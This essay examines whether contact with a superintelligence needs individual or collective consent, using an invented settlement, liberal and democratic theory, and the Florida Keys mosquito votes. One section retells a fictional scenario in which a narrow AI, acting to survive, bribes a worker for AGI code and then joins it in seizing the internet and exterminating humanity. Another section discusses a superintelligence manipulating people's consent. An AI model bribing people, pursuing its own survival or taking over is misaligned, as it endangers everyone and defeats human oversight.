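# Individual versus collective consent to contact with a superintelligence

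## What consent to contact means and why others are affected

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Contact is two-way communication between a person and the system that can carry ideas, advice or technology. A channel is the means of contact, such as a terminal, a link or an envoy. Suppose people one day govern their own territory beside a superintelligence, and one of them wants to open a channel. What that person learns or brings home may change life for everyone else there, so it matters who has the right to consent.

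Four answers have defenders, most of whom developed them for other problems. Under individual opt-in, each adult may accept contact without anyone else's permission. Under a democratic answer, the public that contact would affect decides. A third answer lets a people decide through its own institutions, on the model of the consent that Indigenous peoples give or refuse before outsiders use their lands or collect data about them. The second and third answers are forms of collective consent, in which a group gives or refuses permission through a recognised procedure and the decision binds its members. The fourth, the no-contact principle, comes from the treatment of peoples living in isolation. It bars outsiders from starting contact but allows the community to do so.

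### An invented settlement and its five policies

In this invented case, a settlement of 1,000 adults and their children makes its own laws. It has farms, a school and one clinic, and it borders territory that a superintelligence runs. Nobody in the settlement has had contact with the superintelligence. A nurse at the clinic asks for a link because she has patients she cannot cure and thinks the superintelligence could tell her how. The settlement could adopt any of five policies.

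| Policy | What the rule allows | What the nurse gets |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | No resident has contact, and the settlement turns away messages and envoys. | Nothing |
| One supervised terminal | Residents put questions at a single public terminal while officials watch, keep a record and can end the session. | Advice on her patients, with someone looking on |
| A separate quarter | Residents who want contact move to a district of their own, and the settlement limits what comes back out of it. | A link, if she leaves her street and perhaps her job |
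| Private links for any adult | Any adult may have an unsupervised link at home, and the superintelligence talks only to those who asked. | A link at home |
| Fully open | Anyone may deal with the superintelligence in any way, and it may approach anyone. | A link, while her neighbours get offers they never asked for |

Allowing private links comes closest to individual opt-in, but choosing that policy is still a decision about the whole settlement. If the nurse takes up a link, her neighbour lives in a place where someone has one, and he cannot prevent that by himself.

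Real communities make choices of this kind. According to The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, Amish communities weigh each technology, from roller skates to combustion engines, against the *Ordnung*, their rule of life, before adopting it, and some communities interpret the rules differently from others. ("Amistics" comes from a Neal Stephenson novel, where it means a culture's choices about which technologies to live with.) Like the five policies, the *Ordnung* can allow a technology in one form and forbid it in another.

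### What one person's consent permits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the basic form of consent in medical ethics as one person agreeing to let another do something to her, under some description of what that is. The nurse would be agreeing to let a superintelligence talk to her, question her and perhaps change her mind. Her consent is valid if she is competent, has the relevant information, is free from pressure and can withdraw.

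Competence means the ability to understand the choice and make it. Young children lack it, which is why the private-links policy stops at adults.

The requirement to inform is harder to meet. Lawyers recognise three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what this particular patient would find relevant given her own values. The first standard doesn't help the nurse, because no profession prepares people to meet a superintelligence and so there is no convention to follow. The other two depend on what she would want to know, some of which may be impossible to tell her. The encyclopedia discusses transformative experiences, which change a person's core preferences and which she cannot grasp beforehand. Philosophers disagree about whether fairly offering the known facts is enough in such cases.

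Most philosophers, according to the encyclopedia, understand coercion as a kind of threat: if a person refuses, someone will leave her much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be. Bioethicists also worry about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it clouds judgement. Nobody has threatened the nurse, but she sees no other help for her patients, and some ethicists hold that a person without decent alternatives does not choose voluntarily. That view is too broad because, as the encyclopedia points out, it would also mean that a rich patient whose only hope is an unpleasant drug could not validly agree to take it. The nurse's desperation is a reason to present the offer to her carefully, but probably nothing more.

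Participants in medical research can normally withdraw from a study at any point. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains that European data-protection law also requires consent to be specific and unambiguous. By that standard, consent to one question about one patient would not cover every later conversation. Whether anyone can withdraw from something she has already learnt is a separate difficulty.

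These conditions apply more strictly in some cases than in others. Nobody reads out a long consent form before a routine blood test, but ethicists ask for more robust consent as an intervention becomes riskier, more consequential and more controversial, and as the person carrying it out becomes harder to supervise. Contact with a superintelligence plausibly ranks high on all of these measures.

Suppose the nurse's consent meets all four conditions and is therefore valid. Healey (2018) argues in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* that when X validly consents to Y's doing something, X cancels a duty Y owed X not to do it. Y then usually doesn't wrong X by going ahead, but Y's duties to everyone else remain. If X lets Y eat her salad but Y has promised Z not to, Y still wrongs Z by eating it. In another of Healey's cases, two surgeons agree to have sex when both should be saving a patient's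 life. They don't wrong each other, but they both wrong the patient. The person who consents also keeps some claims. If a patient agrees to either of two operations and the surgeon picks the one she believes is worse, the surgeon still fails in her duty of care.

So the nurse's consent allows the superintelligence to do things to her that would otherwise wrong her, but it gives no such permission regarding her neighbours. She may still not need their permission, because people can be made worse off without being wronged, as when a baker loses customers to a better baker. Someone who favours individual opt-in can accept Healey's whole account and argue that the neighbours are in the baker's position. An opponent has to show that at least some of them are more like the surgeons' patient, because they have a claim that contact would violate.

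Existing practice gives some support to both sides. According to the encyclopedia, individual consent has authority only where third parties are not in severe jeopardy, which suggests that a grave enough risk to the neighbours would matter. It also notes that changes to traffic rules affect accident rates on a large scale, yet nobody thinks each citizen must agree to them. But a public authority makes those changes and is accountable for them, whereas the nurse is a private person.

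### Four routes from one person to the rest

A spillover is an effect of one person's contact on people who did not agree to it. Spillovers can happen without anyone intending them. In simulations reported in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), an assistant that served one user reduced a bystander's power to act in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the set-up. In the settlement, spillovers could reach neighbours by four routes, and the strength of the neighbours' claims depends on the route.

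The most ordinary way for contact to affect others is through ideas. The nurse comes home convinced that the settlement should bring up its children differently, and she persuades half her street. Residents persuade one another all the time without needing permission, which weakens any objection to this kind of spillover, but two things strengthen the objection. First, harmful ideas can spread widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the problems that very rapid AI progress would bring, gives the example of belief in witches, which led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. Second, the neighbours would be hearing, second-hand, arguments composed by a superintelligence they never agreed to listen to.

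The claim is much stronger with technologies. The nurse brings back a method for making a medicine, and someone else uses the same equipment to make a pathogen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid technological progress would make gene synthesis cheaper and reduce the expertise needed to make a bioweapon. A neighbour who objects to that risk is objecting to severe jeopardy, which is what limits individual consent in medicine.

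Competition can put pressure on people even when no one persuades or endangers them. Farmers with links get better harvests, and farmers without them must get links too or sell their farms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar danger among countries and companies, where careful actors may lower their standards to keep pace with reckless ones. A village market is smaller and more personal, so custom might limit the pressure there. A defender of opt-in will say that this is the baker's case again, but the pressure also weakens the claim that everyone with a link chose it freely. If a hundred farmers get links because ten did, all hundred have agreed and no one has threatened them, but some would have preferred that nobody had one.

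The last route is disclosure of information about others. To get advice about a patient, the nurse describes him, his family and what he told her in confidence. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) distinguishes three ways one person's disclosures expose another. An observer can learn about someone through social ties, as when the nurse talks about her brother. An observer can also infer a person's unknown trait from similar people whose trait is known, so a few candid residents reveal what the others are probably like. Finally, a disclosure can show how someone differs from the rest. If 900 residents describe their day, the habits of the remaining hundred stand out.

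*Who are you?* (2026) describes an AI impersonator built using an archive of personal messages. The archive included 2,949 people who had not explicitly consented, among them friends, colleagues and partners. That is almost three times the adult population of the settlement. The researchers removed third parties' names, and the paper notes that this can limit the system's ability to recall useful information. The nurse would face the same trade-off, since a description that hides who the patient is may also hide the symptom that matters.

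Designers have worked on this route more than on the others, at least for today's assistants. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built on large language models, found that the consent tools in use mainly control what an assistant senses, captures or shares. These tools could protect the nurse's patients but wouldn't help the farmer whose competitor has a link.

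The five policies also block different routes. Officials at a supervised terminal could stop the nurse from naming a patient or copying down a dangerous method, but they could hardly stop her from changing her mind. A separate quarter might contain technologies and disclosures but still put pressure on the rest of the settlement if the two sides trade.

### Who decides, by what rule, and what the losers are owed

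People who argue about the nurse's request may be arguing about three different questions. The first is whether permission must come from the nurse, the settlement, or some wider public that contact would also affect. The second is what rule to use for giving permission, which becomes a real problem when a group must give it. The third is what the settlement owes to those who lose.

A vote would settle only part of this. It assumes that permission is the settlement's to give, and it leaves open whether 501 votes are enough and what happens to the other 499 people. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) shows that the voting rule alone takes considerable work to define. The paper derives a society's consent from the consent of its individual members, and one of its principles is that an option should not receive society's consent if only a few voters consent to it. According to the paper,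 the number that counts as sufficient depends on the application.

Some people lose out whichever way the decision goes. A willing dissenter wants contact in a community that has refused it, as the nurse would under the closed policy, and an unwilling dissenter refuses contact in a community that has accepted it. The settlement might owe either of them compensation, an exemption, a say in the next decision, or exit, meaning the chance to leave and live under another rule. Such obligations can arise whoever has the right to decide. One can consistently hold that the nurse may decide alone but must make up for any harm to her neighbours, or that the settlement may refuse her but must then help her leave.

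### What stands in for direct evidence

Few authors have written on who may consent to contact. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) finds no established literature on the related question of how to assign a limited governing role to a superintelligence, and borrows from five neighbouring bodies of theory.

A forum note, *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, comes closest to addressing this question ("fooming" is slang for an AI's very rapid self-improvement). It proposes that every living person should be able to move to a world without artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. That world might be a separate galaxy that nothing outside can affect. People there might still have a system for jointly requesting services from AIs. Individuals would therefore choose where to live, and the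 group would perhaps choose what to let in afterwards. The note can leave the first choice to individuals only because people who choose differently would live a galaxy apart, which removes all four routes. The residents of the settlement have no such separation, since they share a clinic. One reader replied that humanity might fracture into a million or a billion galaxies and lose its unity, so even perfect separation has a drawback for people who value living among others.

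Most of the evidence therefore has to come from political philosophy on liberty and democratic authority, medical ethics, the law and practice of Indigenous consent, the history of contact with isolated peoples, the dispute over sending messages to extraterrestrials, and studies of how people and AI systems influence one another. Each of these comparisons fails in some respect, and most share a serious weakness, which is that the party asking for consent, whether a doctor, a mining company or a government, is human. It may mislead or bully people, but it cannot reliably predict how each person will answer each possible way of asking.

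A superintelligence that asks for consent may be able to predict the answer and influence it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects advanced AI to produce fluent arguments for narrow audiences, even for false claims, and to model accurately how key people will behave. It also says that AI's overall effect on human reasoning will probably be good. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if a system's own operation forms people's preferences, satisfying the preferences they reveal shapes those people rather than serving them. So even if the nurse's consent is informed and unpressured, the superintelligence might have produced it. It could also have produced a unanimous vote of the settlement, so this problem does not by itself favour collective over individual consent.

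The forum note proposes minimizing AI influence on people before asking them, and ideally asking them as they were before AGI existed. The settlement cannot go back that far, but it can hold its debate before the nurse asks her first question. Once the settlement adopts any policy other than closed, some of the people voting on whether to keep it will already have talked to the superintelligence.

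## The case for letting each person choose

The nurse can first appeal to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of the individual against the majority. It holds that society may force or pressure an adult only to prevent harm to other people, which philosophers call the harm principle. Neighbours may reason or plead with someone for her own good, but they may not compel her, because "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". If contact could harm only the nurse, perhaps by leaving her obsessed or miserable, the settlement could warn her but would have to let her go ahead.

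Mill thinks people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else does, and that when a majority interferes in private lives, it mostly follows its own tastes. He trusts majorities more when conduct affects others, because voters are then judging their own interests. The nurse's opponents can use that concession against her once she admits that a link would affect others on the street.

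He also exempted children and the peoples he called barbarians from his principle, and he thought a despot could legitimately rule such peoples for their own improvement. A modern individualist has to reject the exemption for "barbarians". A superintelligence could use the same excuse to rule everyone in the settlement.

### Freedom to listen

Most contact is talk, and Mill defends free discussion even more strongly than free action. He argues that silencing an opinion harms the people who would have heard it, because they lose the chance to correct an error if the opinion is true, and the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from answering it if it is false. Anyone who suppresses an opinion also assumes that they cannot be mistaken. Mill considers the objection that governments act on fallible judgement whenever they levy a tax or fight a war, and answers that we may act on a belief only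 because others have been free to contest it and have failed to refute it. If a settlement let nobody hear the superintelligence's case, people would lose one way of finding out whether refusing contact was wise.

The practical danger of supervised access is that gatekeepers could monopolize knowledge. As Mill describes it, the Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books to answer them, while lay people needed special permission, which was hard to get. The supervised terminal could work the same way. If officials can read every session, refuse questions and cut answers, they will soon know things about medicine and farming that nobody else can check. Private links for any adult would prevent that monopoly. A public record of the sessions might also prevent it, though patients would lose some privacy, so this is an objection to secretive supervision more than to supervision as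 such.

International law also offers the nurse some support. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers". The right to receive belongs to the listener, so she could claim it whether or not a superintelligence has any right to speak. Governments may restrict this freedom only by law and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals. A settlement afraid of pathogens could invoke several of those grounds but would have to show that refusing her was necessary.

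The treaty binds only states that have joined it. It covers information, so it gives nobody a right to bring machines home. Article 19 also protects the right to hold opinions without interference and permits no restriction of that right, so residents who feared manipulation could cite it too.

### When neighbours change their minds

The nurse's new ideas about raising children have persuaded half her street, and the other half is unhappy about it. T. M. Scanlon's 1972 article *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* gives her a defence. Scanlon argued that two kinds of harm can never justify a law against speech. One is that hearers form false beliefs. The other is damage that hearers do merely because the speech convinced them an act was worth doing. He reasoned that people who regard themselves as entitled to weigh reasons and reach their own beliefs could not give a government authority to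 shield them from bad arguments.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare discuss this distinction using a bank robbery. A getaway driver gives the robber the means, and someone who threatens or pays him gives him new reasons. An adviser who only persuades him that the robbery is a good idea leaves him to judge reasons he already had. The notes raise the question of whether the adviser is less responsible than the driver, and many people will doubt that he is. Scanlon's principle can still hold if he isn't, because it limits the reasons a government may give for restricting speech, whoever is to blame for the robbery.

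On this view, the persuaded half of the street listened to the nurse, compared what she said with what they knew, and made up their own minds. A neighbour who calls that an injury is claiming that the others can't be trusted with an idea, which is hard to reconcile with trusting them to vote.

*Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) revives Scanlon's argument and sets it within an account of tolerance. Tolerating something means not interfering with it, and interference means attempted coercion or constraint, so civil argument doesn't count as interference. Communication requires both speaking and hearing, so enough interference with hearing makes speaking pointless. Godfrey-Smith also separates levels of tolerance. The settlement could tolerate whatever residents say and hear, yet stop anyone who cuts the nurse's cable. This wouldn't be hypocritical, because the settlement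 would be refusing to tolerate interference with other people's choices.

He also raises the objection that coercion is not the only kind of harm. The speech he wants to protect may aim to influence people, as long as it leaves their choice intact. The nurse easily meets that condition, because her neighbours have argued with her for years and know her enthusiasms. It is harder to meet when a superintelligence has tailored its arguments to each listener. If those arguments work equally well whether or not they are true, it would be misleading to say that the neighbours decided by their own judgement. How persuasive the arguments would remain when the nurse retold them is an empirical question.

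In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, Scanlon says he came to think his 1972 theory mistaken in important respects, although he still prefers theories based on autonomy to those based on democracy. By 1978 he was already weighing the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders. The neighbours who never wanted to hear about the link are bystanders, so his later approach considers their interests in a way the 1972 theory did not.

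Mill's defence of free speech may also be less absolute than it looks. Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, reads him as treating speech much as he treats trade, as conduct that affects others and that society may regulate but usually does best to leave alone. Mill's own example is the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. A newspaper may print it, but the law may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. If Riley is right, the case for leaving the nurse's talk alone depends on predicting that free talk will turn out well, and that prediction is based entirely on experience of people talking to other people.

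### Effects that bypass judgement

Even in 1972, Scanlon accepted that the law may stop some speech. He imagined an inventor who discovers how to make nerve gas in an ordinary kitchen and hands out the recipe on leaflets. The law may stop him because he is giving people the means to do harm, much as if he were handing out the gas. Some of what the nurse brings home could be like that recipe. If someone uses a method she brought back to make a pathogen, the neighbours fall ill whatever they believe.

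Social disruption can also bypass a person's judgement. Suppose most families get links and teach their children at home, and the school closes for lack of pupils. A mother who wanted the school loses it because of other parents' judgement, without having been persuaded of anything herself.

Mill treats these two cases differently. If conduct causes definite damage to an individual or the public, or a definite risk of it, the conduct falls outside "the province of liberty" and the law may step in. The pathogen case clearly meets this test. But he thinks society should put up with what he calls constructive injury, a vague or contingent loss from conduct that breaks no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person. The mother is identifiable and her loss is real, but the other parents probably owed her no duty to keep their children in school.

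Mill is similarly relaxed about competition. He says that anyone who succeeds in a crowded profession gains from other people's disappointment, and that society steps in only against fraud, treachery or force. This argument favours the farmers with links. But Mill also accepts that a law might guarantee a weekly day of rest, because some people's working can force others to work. If everyone worked on Sundays, he says, they would do seven days' work for six days' wages. Farmers who get links only because their competitors have them could make the same complaint, so even Mill's individualism allows a common rule when some people's choices force others to make the same choice.

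His treatment of poisons suggests how to handle dangerous methods. People buy poisons for useful purposes as well as for murder, so he opposes both banning them and requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase. Instead, the seller should label the poison and record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. In the settlement, anyone who took a hazardous technique from a link could have to register it in the same way. A register works by making misuse easy to trace and punish, so it would do little about a mistake that killed hundreds of people before anyone checked the records.

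### Nozick on risky acts

A "definite risk" might be one chance in ten or one in a million. Robert Nozick's libertarian book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) examines how a society that takes individual rights seriously should treat risk. Nozick pictures each person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with consent. He asks whether society should forbid all crossings without consent, or allow them as long as the victim receives enough compensation to be no worse off than before.

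Allowing any injury as long as the victim is compensated has several faults. If a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month frightened, and if he never breaks it, nobody will compensate you for the fear. Full compensation also leaves the whole gain with the person who causes the injury, whereas a victim who could bargain beforehand might have got a share. No payment can make up for some injuries, above all death, and some people who cause injuries can't pay.

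Forbidding everything would be no better. People would live in fear of punishment for accidents. It may be impossible to find out in advance whom an act will affect, or so expensive to ask them all that society loses something valuable. Nozick therefore lets a person act without asking, if he pays compensation afterwards, when the act doesn't cause general fear and getting consent first would be too expensive. He admits that he has no precise principle for deciding which acts qualify.

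Risk makes it harder to say when an act violates someone's rights. If stealing a penny violates them, a one-in-a-billion chance of taking it might too, and Nozick finds no principled cutoff in the natural-rights tradition. Small risks also add up. Fifty links that each carry a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an outbreak produce a combined yearly chance of nearly 5%, even though no single link seems alarming. A society can forbid a risky act, allow it if the people it actually hurts are compensated, or allow it if everyone it endangers is compensated. Nozick considers compensating everyone fairer but hugely cumbersome. Compensating only the injured is cheaper, but it fails when the injury is death.

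He adds that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe something to the person they stop. Banning an epileptic from driving makes everyone else safer, but he might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and the ban seriously disadvantages him in a society that depends on cars. The people made safer should compensate him for that disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. But people owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer they bar from using an unusually dangerous process if he has other ways to earn a living.

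The parts of the nurse's request can then be judged separately. A question about one patient's symptoms, asked with his permission, puts almost nobody else at risk, so the settlement should allow it. A method that could produce a pathogen is among the acts Nozick would forbid, because she could not pay for the harm an epidemic would cause, and people who died could not be compensated. A new drug for willing patients falls between these cases, and the settlement might allow it if she had insurance or the superintelligence provided a compensation fund.

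The settlement may owe her something for refusing her a link, depending on whether other residents have one. If nobody does, she is in the same position as everyone else, and this principle gives her no claim. But if every other adult has a link and the settlement refuses hers because clinic equipment makes it riskier, her case resembles the epileptic's, and her neighbours should help her get advice some other way.

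Nozick developed this account as part of an argument that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that this argument fails at every step. If Warren is right, the puzzles about risk remain, but individualists would need another account of who may enforce the answers.

### One principle, two opposite rules

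The principle that each person decides about his or her own life yields two rules for contact. The permission rule lets each person opt in individually. The veto rule says that contact may affect nobody who has not agreed to it. Both appeal to individual consent, but in the settlement they nearly always conflict.

Under the permission rule, one adult's request is enough to open a channel, and under the veto rule, one adult's refusal is enough to keep the settlement closed, whatever the other 999 want. The rules give the same result only when everybody wants contact or nobody does. A larger population is more likely to include at least one person who asks and at least one who refuses.

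Taken literally, the veto rule is impossible to live under. Young children cannot agree to anything, so their presence alone would keep the settlement closed unless parents could consent for them. The rule would also let a baker stop a competitor from opening next door. Mill attacked a similar idea in the campaign to ban alcohol, whose spokesman claimed that the drink trade invaded his "social rights". Mill thought this amounted to a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they ought, which would justify any violation of liberty.

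Refusing contact affects other people too. If one neighbour's veto keeps the nurse from a cure, her patients bear the result without having agreed to it. A defender of the veto can answer that failing to help is different from doing harm. Mill partly agrees. He holds that people can be answerable for harm they fail to prevent, but treats such cases as exceptions that call for more caution. But the veto rule needs this distinction, because without it, opening a channel and keeping it closed would both break the rule.

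### A consent rule for AI, in fiction

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents stories of how AI might lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. In one story, society adopts something close to the veto rule, though Critch and Tsimerman do not propose it as a policy. After companies start selling AGI, a strong taboo develops against an AGI acting on its own to do anything that affects a person, unless that person has consented to the effect in advance.

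The taboo stops AGI systems from running robots in public or posting on social media unless a human approves. They may suggest actions to people, who then take responsibility for them, or act freely in closed settings where everyone has agreed. Companies build facilities for this, and only people who consent to deal with AGI may enter or communicate with them. Narrow AI, which handles a limited range of tasks, is exempt and still drives cars and produces films for the public.

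If the rule covered every effect, an AGI could not help run a company whose rivals had not agreed to compete with it, or advise a nurse whose patient had not been asked. The society in the story applies the rule only to direct effects, and its AGI systems affect everyone else through employees who have consented. These employees mostly carry out instructions, and many realise that robots could do their jobs if the law allowed it. Companies run by AGI flourish, and people entrust more and more decisions to them.

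The final breakdown begins with a narrow AI at a social media company, a system outside the taboo. The AI decides that it needs wider abilities to survive, so it sends a robot with a bag of cash to a worker at an AGI company. The worker, tempted and a little frightened, hands over the code. The two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots. War follows, and the machines eventually exterminate the survivors.

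The story isn't evidence of how likely any of this is, and its ending depends on the exemption and the theft as much as on the taboo. But it does illustrate a gap in any veto that covers only direct effects. Such a veto becomes the permission rule when the effects reach others through a person who consented, as they would through the nurse under private links. Mill's principle has the same gap, because he defines the private sphere as conduct that affects only the individual "directly, and in the first instance".

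### Which effects would wrong a neighbour

An individualist can avoid choosing between the two rules by treating most effects on other people like a baker's loss of customers to a better baker, which wrongs no one. Nozick, too, would let a society forbid an act only if it crosses the boundary of someone's rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held in a later book that a society may compel people to observe only an "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights, or rights against certain kinds of treatment. On this view, the nurse may accept contact without asking anyone, as long as she wrongs nobody, and a neighbour may veto only acts that would wrong him.

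This reply is good, but it works only if the list of wrongs fits this kind of contact. Force, threats and fraud are easy to include. The list must also include breach of confidence, or the nurse could trade her patients' secrets for advice. And it must include imposing a serious physical risk, with a limit on the total risk from all links, because a limit on each link would miss the 5% risk that fifty of them produce together.

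Manipulation is harder to define. A list that left it out would let a superintelligence govern the settlement through persuasion alone, but counting every successful argument as manipulation would bring back the veto. A workable test might be whether the speaker deceived people or exploited a weakness they would want to correct if they knew of it. The speaker's interest matters too. Mill was unsure whether society should tolerate people who make a living by encouraging what it considers harmful, and a superintelligence that gained influence with every new link would raise the same doubt.

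The list also has to specify when someone shares responsibility for what another person does. If the nurse persuades a neighbour to try a new diet, the choice is his, but if she gives him a dangerous method and he uses it carelessly, she shares the blame. The superintelligence should not escape responsibility merely because she brought the method home, or the settlement would have the same loophole as the society in the story.

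The list would exclude lost customers, distaste and ordinary persuasion. It would also exclude the closure of the school, which many residents may find hard to accept. An individualist could offer the mother help with teaching, or the chance to move somewhere that still has a school, without conceding that anyone wronged her. If the list included every change to a shared way of life, one resident could again block everyone else.

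Someone still has to write the list and set the limit on total risk. Nozick notes that deciding which small risks are worth allowing seems to need some central body, and that nobody has described how separate choices could produce the right total. Each of the 1,000 adults might be free to accept or refuse a link, but they would first have to agree on how much total danger to allow from the links.

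## The case for democratic consent

A limit on the total danger from links would apply to everyone in the settlement, so no resident can set it alone. Supporters of democratic consent say that the people who would live with the danger should set the limit together, and many would let the same people decide whether to allow links at all. They rely on the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Mark Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that democracy is good for letting people shape their lives together, and that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces they barely control.

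Nozick attacked the principle with an example about marriage. Four men propose to the same woman, and her answer will matter enormously to each of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. She has a right to choose, even though her choice affects the men. A democrat therefore has to explain why the nurse's request is more like a decision about the water supply than a decision about whom to marry. This is easy when contact leads to a pathogen or a closed school, because these change conditions that all residents share, and the settlement already makes rules about such conditions. But if a conversation with the superintelligence merely convinces the nurse to leave her husband, a vote would be as inappropriate as in Nozick's example.

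### How far the principle reaches

The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), worked out what the all-affected principle implies if taken strictly. A group can't choose its first electorate by voting, since it would already need to know who may vote. The principle seems to solve this by giving votes to everyone the decision affects, but who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Suppose the settlement is considering a farming method from the superintelligence that could foul a river, and a village lies downstream. If the settlement rejects the method, the village is unaffected, so on the simplest reading the villagers had no claim to vote. If it adopts the method, they did have a claim, but this is settled only after the vote.

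Goodin escapes the circle by counting everyone whom the decision might affect, whichever way it goes. But somebody also has to decide which proposals reach the ballot, so he ends up including anyone whom any possible outcome of any possible proposal might affect. This gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything, but he still keeps the principle. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) holds that in an ideal world there need be no limit on who gets the vote, although democracy's own logic would still limit what people may vote on.

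The wide reading is hard to dismiss when the contact is with a superintelligence, because a pathogen or a persuasive doctrine can spread anywhere. Several billion people would then have to decide on the nurse's request, much as some want worldwide consultation before anyone replies to extraterrestrials. The 1,000 adults would be a tiny fraction of the voters deciding about their own clinic.

One way to soften this is to give more voting power to people with more at stake. Angell and Huseby discuss several rules for this in *The All Affected Principle*. One makes a person's voting weight proportional to how much the decision affects her interests relative to other people's. Another, which Goodin proposed with Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. A patient could use most of hers on the decision about the clinic link and leave the school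 timetable to others.

Weighting votes by what each person has at stake can reverse a result. Suppose 100 adults are the nurse's patients or care for one, and all of them want the link. Of the other 900, 350 want it and 550 don't. With equal votes, the link loses by 550 to 450. If the votes of those 100 count more than double, it wins. But the residents who fear an epidemic think they are risking their lives too, so they won't accept that the patients have more than twice as much at stake. The residents would have to settle that disagreement before they could count the votes.

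### Only the people a rule binds

Fung and Gray note that many theories of democracy start instead with a fixed body of citizens in a fixed territory. One justification is that those citizens must obey the law and can be punished for breaking it, so they should be the ones to make it. On this view, the settlement may owe outsiders caution or compensation but not a vote, so the villagers downstream would have to negotiate with it.

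The principle that everyone bound by a law should have a vote keeps the electorate small, but it is still unclear whom it includes. Goodin objects that laws also bind foreigners, who have no part in making them. A settlement that forbids the superintelligence to send unrequested messages is meant to bind the superintelligence. If a superintelligence can have a claim to vote, this principle would seem to give it one.

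The rival principle also supports the nurse if she gets a link when the settlement has never passed a law about them. No rule then binds her neighbours to anything, so they have nothing to vote on. They can propose a ban, and everyone would vote on it because it would bind everyone. But anyone who thinks the neighbours deserved a say *before* she acted is appealing to the effects on them, and so to the all-affected principle.

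### Two electorates in the Florida Keys

In November 2016, two electorates in Florida voted on the same plan on the same day, and one approved it while the other rejected it. The British company Oxitec wanted to release about three million genetically modified male mosquitoes at Key Haven, a small community near Key West. Most of their offspring would die young, which should shrink the local population of a species that carries Zika and dengue. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved the trial that August. According to the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically Modified Mosquitoes*, many residents of the Keys still opposed it, so the local mosquito control district held two non-binding votes.

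Of the two ballot measures on a genetically modified mosquito trial, one was open only to Key Haven residents and the other to all of surrounding Monroe County (Scientific American, *Florida Keys Voters Split on Genetically Modified Mosquito Trial*). The measures were worded similarly. Key Haven's asked whether voters favoured "an effectiveness trial in Key Haven" to suppress a disease-carrying mosquito (ContagionLive, *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida*, 2016). Roen gives the vote counts in *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*.

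| Electorate | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 (35%) | 419 (65%) |
| Monroe County | 23,218 (58%) | 16,912 (42%) |

The county approved the plan by 6,306 votes, almost ten times Key Haven's entire turnout. Even a unanimous vote against the plan in Key Haven would not have changed the county's result.

Both electorates had a reasonable claim to a say. The insects would have flown into Key Haven's homes, but the whole county stood to gain if the method worked against disease. Roen reports that a petition against the trial had more than 168,000 signatures, over twice the population of the Keys, so many of the signers must have lived elsewhere. On Goodin's reading, they too would have had a claim to vote if the trial might have affected them.

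The decision belonged to the district's five-member board. Its chairman, Phil Goodman, thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety, and he expected the board to go ahead elsewhere in the county, according to KFF Health News' *Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes Split A Straw-Poll Vote In The Florida Keys* (2016). The board then approved the contract with Oxitec by three votes to two. Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* quotes Goodman as saying that only two precincts in the county had voted against the mosquitoes. Oxitec first released mosquitoes in the Keys in 2021, using a newer strain, on Cudjoe, Ramrod and Vaca Keys.

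So the county's vote prevailed on holding a trial, and Key Haven in effect kept it off its own streets. The nurse's settlement could similarly put her link in a separate quarter whose residents want it, which would work for effects that stay local. But if the danger is an epidemic, moving the link half a mile won't satisfy the residents of her street if they voted no. If the settlement as a whole voted yes, whoever chooses which vote counts also chooses the outcome.

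### A public condition on building superintelligence

Calls for public consent are already part of the politics of superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

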